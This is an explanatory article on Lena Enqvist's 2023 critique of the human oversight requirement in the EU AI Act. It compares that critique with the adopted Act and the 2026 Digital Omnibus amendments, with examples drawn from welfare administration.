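# Lena Enqvist on human oversight requirements in the EU AI Act

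## Who Lena Enqvist is and which law the 2023 article examined

Lena Enqvist is a Swedish legal scholar at Umeå University who studies how public authorities make decisions and how automating part of the work affects those decisions. Enqvist's article *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, published in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* in 2023, examined the human oversight requirement in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, which was then still a draft. The Act requires that people be able to monitor AI systems in risky uses while they run, disregard their output and stop them. Enqvist asked who these people are, what they are to oversee and when, and warned against trusting the makers of AI systems too much to secure the means of oversight.

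Enqvist is an associate professor specialising in administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers. Umeå University's staff page *Lena Enqvist* also lists Enqvist as a docent, a Swedish research qualification above the doctorate, and as an editor of *Förvaltningsrättslig tidskrift*, Sweden's journal of administrative law since 1938. Much of Enqvist's work concerns social security. One current project, which runs to 2028, is about the legal side of getting employees with mental health problems back to work. Another is about how the state supervises the bodies that run unemployment and social insurance.

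Enqvist's interest in automation grows out of that field. In the lecture *Between Legal and (Non) Responsible AI*, Enqvist explained that social security offices make many decisions, each of which can matter a great deal to the recipient. A software error can therefore affect many decisions. In *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* (2024), Enqvist describes the Australian Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from averaged incomes and sent out around 433,000 faulty notices before the government scrapped it in 2020. In the Netherlands, automated checks wrongly accused some 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

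An administrative lawyer also looks at how a decision applies the law to the facts, which an engineer might not. In the lecture, Enqvist distinguishes prediction from what lawyers call subsumption, the step of relating the facts of a case to a legal rule and its consequence. A machine-learning system draws its output from statistical patterns in data and may predict quite accurately which claims an agency will refuse. The agency must still state which facts counted, which rule it applied and why refusal follows, and an accurate score does not provide these reasons. Someone who oversees a system only for accuracy could therefore miss a fault that would make a decision unlawful.

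The 2023 article came out of the project "Human agency and the rule of law in semi-automated decision-making systems" (HYDE). The Swedish Research Council funded it with 5.8 million kronor, according to Strömgren's *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making*. Markus Naarttijärvi led the project, working with fellow lawyers Enqvist and Therese Enarsson and with Daniel Nylén from the university's informatics department. Enqvist's staff page gives HYDE's dates as 2021–2025, but the older project page, Umeå University's *HYDE*, gives an end date of December 2024. The group wanted to clarify what the human user of a semi-automated system is responsible for and how working with such a system affects that person's judgment. Naarttijärvi told Strömgren that "many legal uncertainties and risks" remain even when a human has some control.

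### The human in the loop

Enarsson, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi described the problem in a 2022 article, "Approaching the human in the loop". The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering. A human is "in" the loop when taking part in every decision a system makes, and "on" the loop when monitoring its overall operation. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* takes this distinction from the EU's expert group on AI. The 2022 article examines human involvement in policing, social welfare and the moderation of online content, where software helps decide whom the police take an interest in, who loses a benefit and which posts are removed.

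The three lawyers call such decisions hybrid, a term that covers everything from officials who decide freely and consult the software for advice to officials who sign whatever it proposes. Wagner calls the latter arrangement "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*. He finds it debatable how much control people really have in self-driving cars, in border searches based on airline passenger records and in social media moderation.

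Law helps to produce these hybrids. Organisations have reason to keep a person in the process because there are rules against full automation and because someone must be able to answer for the result. The difficulty starts when the law treats the outcome as simply that person's decision. Suppose a benefits agency's system scores each claim, and a caseworker with a few minutes per file signs the refusals. Because a human has signed, the special rules for purely automated decisions may no longer apply, which is Wagner's objection to rubber-stamping. The caseworker is responsible for the refusal but may have no way to tell a sound score from a bad one. A claimant who asks for reasons will get the caseworker's, which may have little to do with what determined the score.

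The 2022 authors also do not think that one rule about human involvement could work everywhere. They want lawyers to assess each hybrid system against the data protection, constitutional and administrative law that applies in its setting. A police force works under a separate EU directive on data in law enforcement, a benefits agency works under general data protection law and national rules of procedure, and a social media company is not a public authority. The article is a legal analysis with a research agenda. It does not measure how often officials defer to software, and its authors call for empirical work on such questions because reading statutes cannot answer them.

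### What Article 22 of the GDPR restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a benefit clearly qualifies, but this special rule may not apply if a human signs the decision.

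Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a prohibition or only a right that each person had to invoke, which would have let an agency automate freely until somebody objected. In December 2023, a few months after Enqvist's article on the AI Act appeared, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that it was a prohibition.

However, the prohibition has large exceptions. The important one for public authorities allows solely automated decisions where EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Public benefits are already based on legislation, so this exception would, in Enqvist's words, "seemingly open the gates rather wide" for full automation. Using health data or other sensitive data requires a further justification, such as a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

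Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act contains one broad provision allowing authorities to make decisions automatically, with no criteria for when they may do so. The Swedish legislature considered the ordinary procedural safeguards, which apply to both manual and automated cases, sufficient, but Enqvist doubts this. The court's 2023 ruling requires a legal basis precise enough to show which processing of personal data it permits and which safeguards apply, and on Enqvist's reading a general permission cannot meet that standard on its own. Other legislation, such as the statute governing a particular benefit, may supply the missing precision, even if it does not mention the GDPR.

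Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply to a hybrid decision in which an official takes a real part. Data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement does not count, and the 2023 ruling narrowed the exception further. The case concerned a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank formally had the last word. An agency that relies on its officials' signatures alone therefore runs a legal risk that was less obvious when Enarsson, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi wrote in 2022.

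Both developments only change when Article 22 applies. When an official really takes part in a decision, Article 22 sets no standard for how well that official can do the job. It does not require the official to understand the system or the software to make disagreement possible in practice.

### What the Commission proposed in April 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Unlike the GDPR, which sets conditions for processing personal data, the AI Act sets conditions for the design and use of AI systems, Enqvist notes, so the two laws can apply to the same benefits office in quite different ways.

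The draft's rules grew stricter with risk, as Griesel and Matschak (2025) describe in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. The draft banned a few practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. High-risk AI systems could enter the market only if they met a long list of requirements, including human oversight. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, had to make clear to people that they were dealing with a machine. All other systems, the great majority, stayed largely free of new duties. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models were added later, during the negotiations.

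*AI-Based Decision-Making and the Human Oversight Requirement Under the AI Act* sets out two reasons a system can be high-risk. It may belong to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Or its use may fall within an area listed in an annex to the Act, such as education, hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration or the courts. The list also covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether someone is entitled to public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on how authorities buy AI, therefore treats welfare administration as a high-risk field.

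The draft AI Act classified systems by their purpose, whether or not a person signed off on the result. The caseworker's scoring tool would therefore count as high-risk, even though it might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The adopted Act is somewhat more lenient because it exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Listed systems that profile people are never exempt.

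All of this assumes that the software is an AI system. The Commission defined the term by technique and included logic- and knowledge-based approaches along with machine learning. The adopted definition, which Enqvist calls the first legal definition of AI within the EU, depends instead on whether a system "infers" from its input how to produce an output. That is harder to apply to rule-based software, which follows fixed rules written by people, and much of the automation in public offices is of this kind.

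The proposal divided duties between two main parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer*, which the 2021 draft called the "user", uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A software company that sells a scoring tool is the provider, and the agency that runs it on benefit claims is the deployer, while the individual caseworker is neither. An agency that builds a tool for its own use is both, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought becomes a provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

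Keeping a human involved was already a familiar idea in European law when the Commission wrote this. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, traces it through the GDPR and earlier data protection law, and also finds it in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But these rules apply to particular decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against decisions made without a human, and the Digital Services Act bars platforms from settling users' complaints by automated means alone. The AI Act's requirement applies to the high-risk system itself, whether or not it handles personal data and whether or not an official signs the result. It also takes effect much earlier, because before any deployer uses a system, the provider must build it so that people can oversee it. Enqvist called this the first "general and sharp worded" human oversight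 requirement for AI systems in European law.

Under the GDPR, the authority that decides on a benefit is responsible for how it processes the claimant's data. Under the AI Act, the authority is still responsible for its decisions, but it depends on the provider for the displays, warnings and stop functions that its staff are supposed to use to keep control. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the split of responsibility between the provider and the deployer, here the authority, as asymmetric. Their concern is automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act requires providers to make awareness of this bias possible, but the people who may succumb to it work for the deployer.

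## What the 2023 article says about what is overseen, when and by whom

Article 14 of the Commission proposal contains the human oversight requirement, and Article 29 sets out the duties of deployers. Enqvist asks what is overseen, when and by whom. The answers matter because the same requirement can lead to very different kinds of oversight. According to *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of industry views on AI ethics and compliance, Enqvist pointed out that the results vary with the process, person and time that are chosen.

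When an agency uses software to score benefit claims, people can oversee the same system at different points. A caseworker who checks each score can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the claimant. A supervisor who reads the monthly figures might notice that refusals in one district have doubled, which no single file would reveal. According to the same study, Enqvist found that the EU was writing oversight into law without any precedent for what a "human-centric" approach involves, and that it left providers a lot of room for interpretation.

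### What people are to oversee

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) first treats the system as the thing to oversee. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14(4) then lists what the oversight measures must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate to the circumstances":

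- fully understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system informs or advises people who make decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

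Overseers should be able to monitor and stop the system as a whole, interpret and override single outputs, and stay aware of automation bias in their own judgment. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, sort these abilities into understanding and acting. They conclude that the adopted Act, which kept this basic structure, never defines what specifically needs overseeing. They do not consider this a fault, because suitable oversight depends on the system, its risks and where people use it.

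Effects on people are part of the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But none of the five abilities involves following what happens to people after a decision. A caseworker could have all five without learning how many refused claimants later won an appeal.

Oversight is meant to address risks that arise when a deployer uses the system for its "intended purpose" or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The proposal defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as described in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The provider's description therefore helps to determine which risks the overseer should look for. Oversight is meant especially for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce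 risks through design as far as possible, control those they cannot eliminate, and inform deployers about the risks that remain.

These aims are narrower than those scholars often have in mind. Article 14 does not mention autonomy, but Corrêa and colleagues count Enqvist among several authors who connect human oversight with human autonomy, in the sense of self-determination.

Corrêa and colleagues credit Enqvist with the point that transparency and oversight depend on each other. Article 12 of the proposal requires systems to log events automatically, and Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. Without such features, an overseer has little information to work with, whatever is being overseen. An overseer who can interpret and monitor a system also makes its workings clearer to the others who use it.

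### When they are to do it

Article 14 of the proposal requires that oversight be possible "during the period in which the AI system is in use", but the provider must settle the measures at the design stage, before the system reaches the market. Corrêa and colleagues read this requirement together with Article 9, which requires continuous risk management throughout a system's life, and conclude that oversight should run from first use until shutdown. *Trust and Transparency in AI* reports that Enqvist similarly wanted ongoing monitoring, so that people address risks and biases before something goes wrong.

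Although oversight is continuous, the proposal requires a person to check each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and the system's logs must identify them. A benefits agency could comply without requiring anyone to check individual refusals.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, Enqvist found it unclear how long human intervention should last and what should trigger or intensify it. If a tool's refusal rate jumps from 12% to 20% in a month, Article 14 does not specify whether anyone must look into it, or how soon.

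Article 29 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and to interrupt it after a "serious incident" or certain malfunctions. It has no intermediate step at which staff would start checking more files. The proposal's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A series of wrongly refused benefits does not obviously qualify, so the agency would have to judge for itself whether it was facing a risk or a malfunction.

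### Who they are

Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the provider chooses the measures and must describe them in the instructions for use.

Deployers must then follow those instructions and use them to monitor the system. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* reads Article 29 as obliging deployers to implement the oversight measures, which is more than the nominal human involvement that can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But Article 29 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities for this purpose. An agency could decide how many caseworkers to assign and how many files each should handle in a day.

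The proposal is vaguest about who does the overseeing. Article 14 refers to "the individuals to whom human oversight is assigned" without specifying who assigns it or what qualifications they need. A recital in the explanatory preamble adds that the measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that these people have the necessary competence, training and authority. Since the provider identifies the measures, a software company would be expected to guarantee the authority of people who work for another organisation. It can offer training, but it can't authorise a junior caseworker to overrule a score that management trusts.

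### The argument against relying on providers

Enqvist warns against relying too heavily on providers for the "oversight infrastructure" of high-risk AI systems. This infrastructure includes the displays, logs, controls and instructions that people need to oversee the systems.

Enqvist starts from the premise that oversight depends on transparency. An overseer needs a system that shows how it is working, and the provider decides what it shows. The requirement is new, and Enqvist finds that it leaves much to the provider's interpretation. Because the results of oversight vary so much with the process, person and time chosen, the provider, who fills most of these gaps under the proposal, also decides much of how well the law protects people.

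Under the proposal, providers of most listed systems, including those for public benefits, would assess their own compliance. This adds to the concern because no outside body would check their reading of "effectively" or "appropriate" before a sale. Providers also have a commercial reason to read these words narrowly, since a benefits agency usually buys such a tool to save staff time, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved.

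Even well-equipped overseers can oversee poorly. According to *Trust and Transparency in AI*, Enqvist noted that people may rely too heavily on an AI system's output, or may counter it unfairly and bring in their own biases. The proposal mentions only the first risk, and addresses it by stating that overseers should "remain aware" of it.

Corrêa and colleagues give a further reason for caution, which is that providers choose the measures without knowing everything the deployer knows about where and how people will use the system. A machine-learning system may also change after the sale, in which case the provider would have to keep reassessing measures it chose earlier. They propose several remedies of their own:

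- Providers and deployers should work out oversight measures together before the deployer first uses the system.
- Providers should design flexible interfaces, so that deployers can choose when a person steps in.
- Deployers should test the overseers' tasks, give them enough time and tell them when to intervene.

### A firm and an agency that never met

A hypothetical firm sells a benefit-screening tool to an agency whose caseworkers it has never met. The tool scores each claim by how likely the claimant is to be ineligible. The firm adds an override button, displays the main reason for each score and states in the instructions for use that a trained caseworker should review every high score. The agency follows the instructions and allows six minutes per claim.

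Many people in the agency's district do seasonal work and earn most of their yearly income in three months. This pattern was rare in the data the firm used, so the tool gives these people high scores and displays "irregular income" as the reason. The caseworkers see the score first, then the reason, which is true and sounds plausible. They rarely press the override button.

Each of Enqvist's questions applies to part of this failure. The caseworkers oversee individual scores, so nobody notices that the high scores are concentrated among seasonal workers. They review a claim only after the tool has scored it, and no rule requires them to look more closely when high scores become more common. The firm decided what reviewers see and in what order without knowing anything about them. On this last problem, Corrêa and colleagues mention that a deployer may want its staff to form their own view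 before they see the output, but the provider's design can prevent it.

The firm also bore some responsibility under the proposal. Article 9 required providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they could expect of the deployer, as well as the environment in which it would use the system. Article 10 required them to use data that took account of the geographical setting. But the firm could meet the Article 9 duty with a reasonable guess about caseworkers in general, and it did not have to visit the agency before the sale. The proposal also provided for post-market monitoring, in which providers collect experience from the use of their systems, but by then the agency might have refused hundreds of claims.

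The agency could have protected itself by securing, in the purchase contract, the right to examine how the tool treats different groups. It might then have found the pattern early. *The contractual vacuum* argues that a reviewer who lacks the contractual rights or the technical means to understand an output does not exercise legal oversight in any substantial sense.

The example supports Enqvist's warning but also shows a limit to it, because the agency chose the six minutes and no provider, however trustworthy, could have changed them. Besides leaving a great deal to providers, the proposal required rather little of deployers.

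### The case for placing the duties on providers

The Commission had good reasons to start with the provider. An agency that buys finished software usually cannot add a stop function, record events that the system does not log or make an opaque score interpretable. It may not even be able to tell what the system is bad at. The *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) interprets the five abilities in Article 14(4) at a technical, a socio-technical and a governance level. Its technical part begins with the system's engineers, who are to describe accurately what the system can and cannot do.

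Duties on providers also have a wider effect, because a firm that builds a good override function once supplies it to all its customers, including small municipalities with no data scientists. If the law placed the whole duty on those municipalities, they would be responsible for something they could not build. Article 29 also counts against the proposal's critics, since it requires deployers to monitor the system and stop using it when they see signs of danger.

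This defence is convincing for stop buttons and logs but weaker for interpretability, because a provider cannot tell from the design alone whether an explanation will help. Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took explanations as a general sign that a system was competent and did not engage with them. Explanations can even increase trust in a malfunctioning system. People also tend to perform poorly when they suddenly have to take over from an automated process in a difficult situation. To find out whether its oversight measures work, a provider would have to watch caseworkers use the tool, which requires the deployer's help. The best argument for provider duties therefore also supports requiring providers and deployers to cooperate, which the proposal did not do.

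### The objection that this literature neglected fairness

Corrêa and colleagues argue that the legal literature, in which they include Enqvist's article and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), overlooked how human involvement is supposed to make decisions fairer. A person might satisfy every item in Article 14(4) and still approve unfair results if nobody has told them to check for fairness.

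They distinguish three meanings of fairness. The first is non-discrimination, which requires overseers who know the people and places that a system affects. In the example, someone familiar with the district would have recognised seasonal workers behind the label "irregular income". The second is accountability, which requires a person or organisation that can be liable for harm, since an AI system cannot be. Accountability is misplaced if the law makes the caseworker answerable for choices that the provider or the agency's management made. Corrêa and colleagues call these appointed overseers the last and weakest link in the chain. The third is empathy, which can lead a person to look into circumstances the system did not take into account.

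Court rulings give the objection some support. Corrêa and colleagues cite case C-817/19, which concerned automated checks of airline passenger data. The Court of Justice required member states to give the officials who review matches "clear and precise rules" to help them respect fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. Article 14 has the same aim in general terms, because non-discrimination is among the fundamental rights it is meant to protect. But it has no instructions on how the overseer should look for discrimination, and an official who sees one file at a time will seldom find it.

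The objection to Enqvist is only partly fair. Enqvist was concerned with biases, both those that ongoing monitoring should catch and those that overseers bring with them. Corrêa and colleagues also identify many of the same weak points, such as the provider's dominant role and the missing rules on duration. They mainly add a standard for judging whether oversight has worked, which the proposal's list of abilities does not supply.

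Empathy is the hardest part of that standard to apply in a benefits office. A caseworker can make allowances for a claimant's circumstances only where the law permits it, and leniency towards one claimant may be unfair to the next. Corrêa and colleagues separate empathy from fairness, which they connect with consistent standards. But the seasonal workers in the example would need only a caseworker with enough time to ask when they had earned the money, not leniency.

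## How the critique compares with the Act as adopted and amended

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, the year after Enqvist's article appeared, and amended it in July 2026. The adopted Act keeps the proposal's basic division of work between provider and deployer, but deployers now have more duties, which addresses part of Enqvist's criticism.

| Enqvist's point in 2023 | Commission proposal | Adopted Act | Result |
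|---|---|---|---|
| Providers have much room to interpret what oversight requires | Overseers "fully understand" the system, "as appropriate to the circumstances" | Overseers "properly understand" it; measures must fit its risks, autonomy and context | Partly met |
| It is unclear what triggers human intervention and how long it lasts | No trigger short of a risk, serious incident or malfunction | No trigger short of a risk or serious incident | Left standing |
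| It is unclear who oversees | Competence and authority appear only in the preamble | Deployers must assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Met, in general terms |
| The law trusts providers too much | Providers choose the measures | Providers still choose them, but deployers have more duties | Partly met |
| Overseers may rely too much on the output or counter it unfairly | Mentions only over-reliance | Mentions only over-reliance | Left standing |

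### The new wording of Article 14

The 2021 draft would have required overseers to "fully" understand a system's capacities and limitations. They must now "properly understand" the "relevant" ones, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. This slightly lower standard is realistic, because hardly anyone fully understands a machine-learning system. But the provider now has to judge which capacities are relevant and what counts as properly understanding them, and this is the kind of latitude that worried Enqvist.

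Oversight measures must also be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A tool that stops a benefit unless somebody steps in therefore needs stronger measures than one that makes a suggestion to a caseworker. The requirement gives an authority firmer grounds for telling a provider that its measures are too weak. Griesel and Matschak find that proportionality was decisive in the negotiations. They trace the idea to the EU's expert group on AI, which thought intensive testing might make up for weaker human supervision.

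Enqvist's question about timing remains open. Griesel and Matschak describe how the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed several possible arrangements. A person could approve each output before it takes effect or review it afterwards. Staff could watch the system as it runs and step in, or designers could build in limits at which it hands the case to a human. The adopted Act does not prescribe any of these for a benefits system. The European Parliament wanted the design to allow a thorough investigation after an incident, but the adopted Article 14 contains no such clause.

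Article 26, which replaced the draft's Article 29 on deployers, also does not settle when people must step in. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform them immediately, but the Act omits the draft's explicit duty to interrupt the system. However, the definition of a serious incident now includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a series of discriminatory refusals could qualify, although a jump in the refusal rate from 12% to 20% still does not trigger any of these duties by itself.

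The rule that two people must confirm a remote biometric identification is now stricter, but it also has a new exception. The two people must confirm the match separately, and both need the necessary competence, training and authority. The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. It applies if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate.

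Enqvist warned mainly about the provider's power over the oversight infrastructure. Article 14(3) leaves that power in place, because the provider still identifies all the oversight measures. Outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the listed uses, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The provider of a benefits tool therefore still assesses its own system.

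### What deployers must now do

Article 26(2) fixes the vaguest part of the draft by requiring deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". The draft mentioned competence, training and authority only in its preamble and left them to the provider. The duty now falls on the organisation that employs the overseers, which can support a junior caseworker who overrules the system's score.

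However, the Act sets no qualifications and no maximum caseload, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A court might find that the hypothetical agency, which allowed its caseworkers six minutes per claim, did not give them "necessary support", but the agency could reply that staffing is its own decision.

An agency may also appoint the caseworkers who use the tool as its overseers. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines this arrangement in courts, where judges would be responsible for overseeing the decision support system they use. They would review each output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Overseers who also use the tool have to watch for their own over-reliance on it.

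Other parts of Article 26 make oversight easier to check from outside. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and these could show, for example, that a caseworker spends twenty seconds on each high score and accepts them all. Deployers must also tell people when decisions about them involve a high-risk system, and public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

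Article 27 goes further for public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, how they will implement human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs.

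Someone at the hypothetical agency who knew the district might have listed seasonal workers among the groups at risk. But the agency would have to describe its oversight measures in line with the instructions for use, so the provider's choices would shape this document too. The agency must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need approval before it starts.

### Buying a system instead of building one

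Enqvist returned to the division of duties in 2024, when the Act's text was nearly final, in *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*. Enqvist observes that by far the largest share of the duties falls on providers. Public agencies might therefore avoid the most demanding ones by buying machine-learning systems instead of developing them, which could open gaps in accountability and legitimacy. The agency would still exercise public power over claimants, but most of the duties would fall on a firm they have never dealt with.

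An agency's responsibility under the AI Act depends heavily on who wrote the software, which is not the case under the GDPR. Enqvist cites Jacobs and Simon, who point out that because the Act assigns duties to fixed roles, it does not address who has the competence and capability to fulfil them.

Enqvist also explains why this escape route is narrower than it looks. An agency that commissions a tailor-made tool and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider under Article 3(3) of the adopted Act. Under Article 25(1), an agency that buys a finished system becomes a provider if it:

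- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check it makes before the sale. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Changes that result from a system's continued learning do not count if the provider planned and assessed them in advance. Enqvist finds the boundary unclear but thinks a tool for benefit claims would often need modification to suit an agency's tasks. Agencies may also need to train a bought system further on their own material. Many agencies that start as buyers could therefore become providers.

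This can make it legally safer for an agency to leave a tool unchanged than to improve it. The hypothetical agency could have retrained its tool on local claims to handle seasonal work better. But if the provider had not planned for such retraining, the agency might itself have become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

The Digital Omnibus makes the change of role somewhat easier to manage. The original provider must give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, or risk a fine. But it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

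Agencies that only buy a tool are still bound by the GDPR and national administrative law, because Article 26(3) does not affect their other legal duties. The gap therefore mainly concerns the tool's design. An agency that follows the instructions, staffs its oversight properly and completes its Article 27 assessment may comply with the AI Act even if the tool's displays mislead its caseworkers.

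### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier find a similar mismatch in Article 14(4)(b), which requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The causes of automation bias they list include tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, the social environment and how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the working conditions, so an exhausted caseworker may still rely too heavily on the system's score despite the provider's instructions.

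During the negotiations there was some discussion of shifting more responsibility to deployers, but the final Article 14 does not do so. Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close part of the gap by interpretation. They argue that if the legislature thought automation bias important enough to name, the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26(2) should include awareness of it. Deployers would then be responsible for the causes of automation bias that they control. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

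Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat their own duty as only a duty to notify, which a warning on the login screen might satisfy. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which in their view means that someone must check whether the measures work.

Proving a violation would be hard because a single decision rarely shows that an official deferred to a machine out of bias. Psychologists need many data points to establish such bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions.

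Often there is also no agreed correct answer to compare a decision with. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a hiring tool treats a result as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider it fair. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer should follow EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context and judicial intuition than on fixed percentages. This makes it difficult to show that an overseer who accepted the result did so because of automation bias.

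Enqvist also noted the opposite error, in which overseers reject correct outputs, and the Act still does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may even have an incentive to make overseers reject too many outputs, because the Act mentions only over-reliance. The mistaken corrections would harm the deployer, and the people concerned could lose a job or benefit that the system had correctly found them entitled to.

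Article 6(3) exempts certain listed systems from Article 14 if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that officials may defer to such a system regardless of what its provider intended.

### Whether overseers can do the job

Giving deployers more duties helps only if people can oversee AI systems well. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux doubts that they can, because overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Some trust an algorithm too much, while others prefer a human's prediction even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. Caseworkers may be bored or short of time. Auditors who review a system later may be lenient with a firm because they hope for repeat business.

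Laux's remedy comes from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust of office-holders into their institutions, for example through fixed terms and courts. Laux would similarly require institutions to justify their oversight arrangements, rotate auditors, let groups make some decisions and give people ways to challenge the results. Laux also questions the two-person rule for biometric systems, arguing that if it is meant to improve judgment, it should require a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their views.

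The adopted Act goes some way in this direction by letting anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. But Article 27 requires agencies only to describe their oversight, not to show that it works. Laux would welcome such evidence but thought that reading a duty to test oversight into the Commission proposal went too far.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explores methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the hypothetical tool has an override button and that the agency has trained its staff. To find out whether caseworkers catch errors, the inspector might have to slip claims with deliberately wrong scores into their files. Laux and Ruschemeier consider empirical testing a possible "gold standard" for automation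 bias but expect little support for requiring it for every high-risk system.

### The rules after the Digital Omnibus

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply to listed uses, such as public benefits, from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union justified the delay by saying that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

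Public agencies may have even longer to comply. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model reached the market, so an agency could buy an unchanged copy of a 2027 tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

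In 2025 Laux and Ruschemeier thought an amendment of the Act unlikely to happen soon. The EU did amend it a year later, but left Articles 14 and 26 as they were. The changes that matter for oversight are elsewhere:

- **Article 4** used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now only take measures to support its development and need not guarantee any individual's level. The stricter duty in Article 26(2) to appoint competent overseers remains, but does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.
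- **Article 4a**, which is new, allows deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. An agency could check whether refusals fall more heavily on one ethnic group, but it has no duty to do so.
- **Article 27** now lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment they make under data protection law. This saves work, but an assessment written about personal data may not say much about how caseworkers will oversee a tool.

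What counts as effective oversight will depend heavily on technical standards, which the Commission requested from the European standards bodies in May 2023. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to hold both providers and deployers responsible, and to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI so that the requirements develop with the evidence. No such standards had appeared when they wrote, and in July 2026 the preamble to the Omnibus still described the preparation of the standards as delayed.

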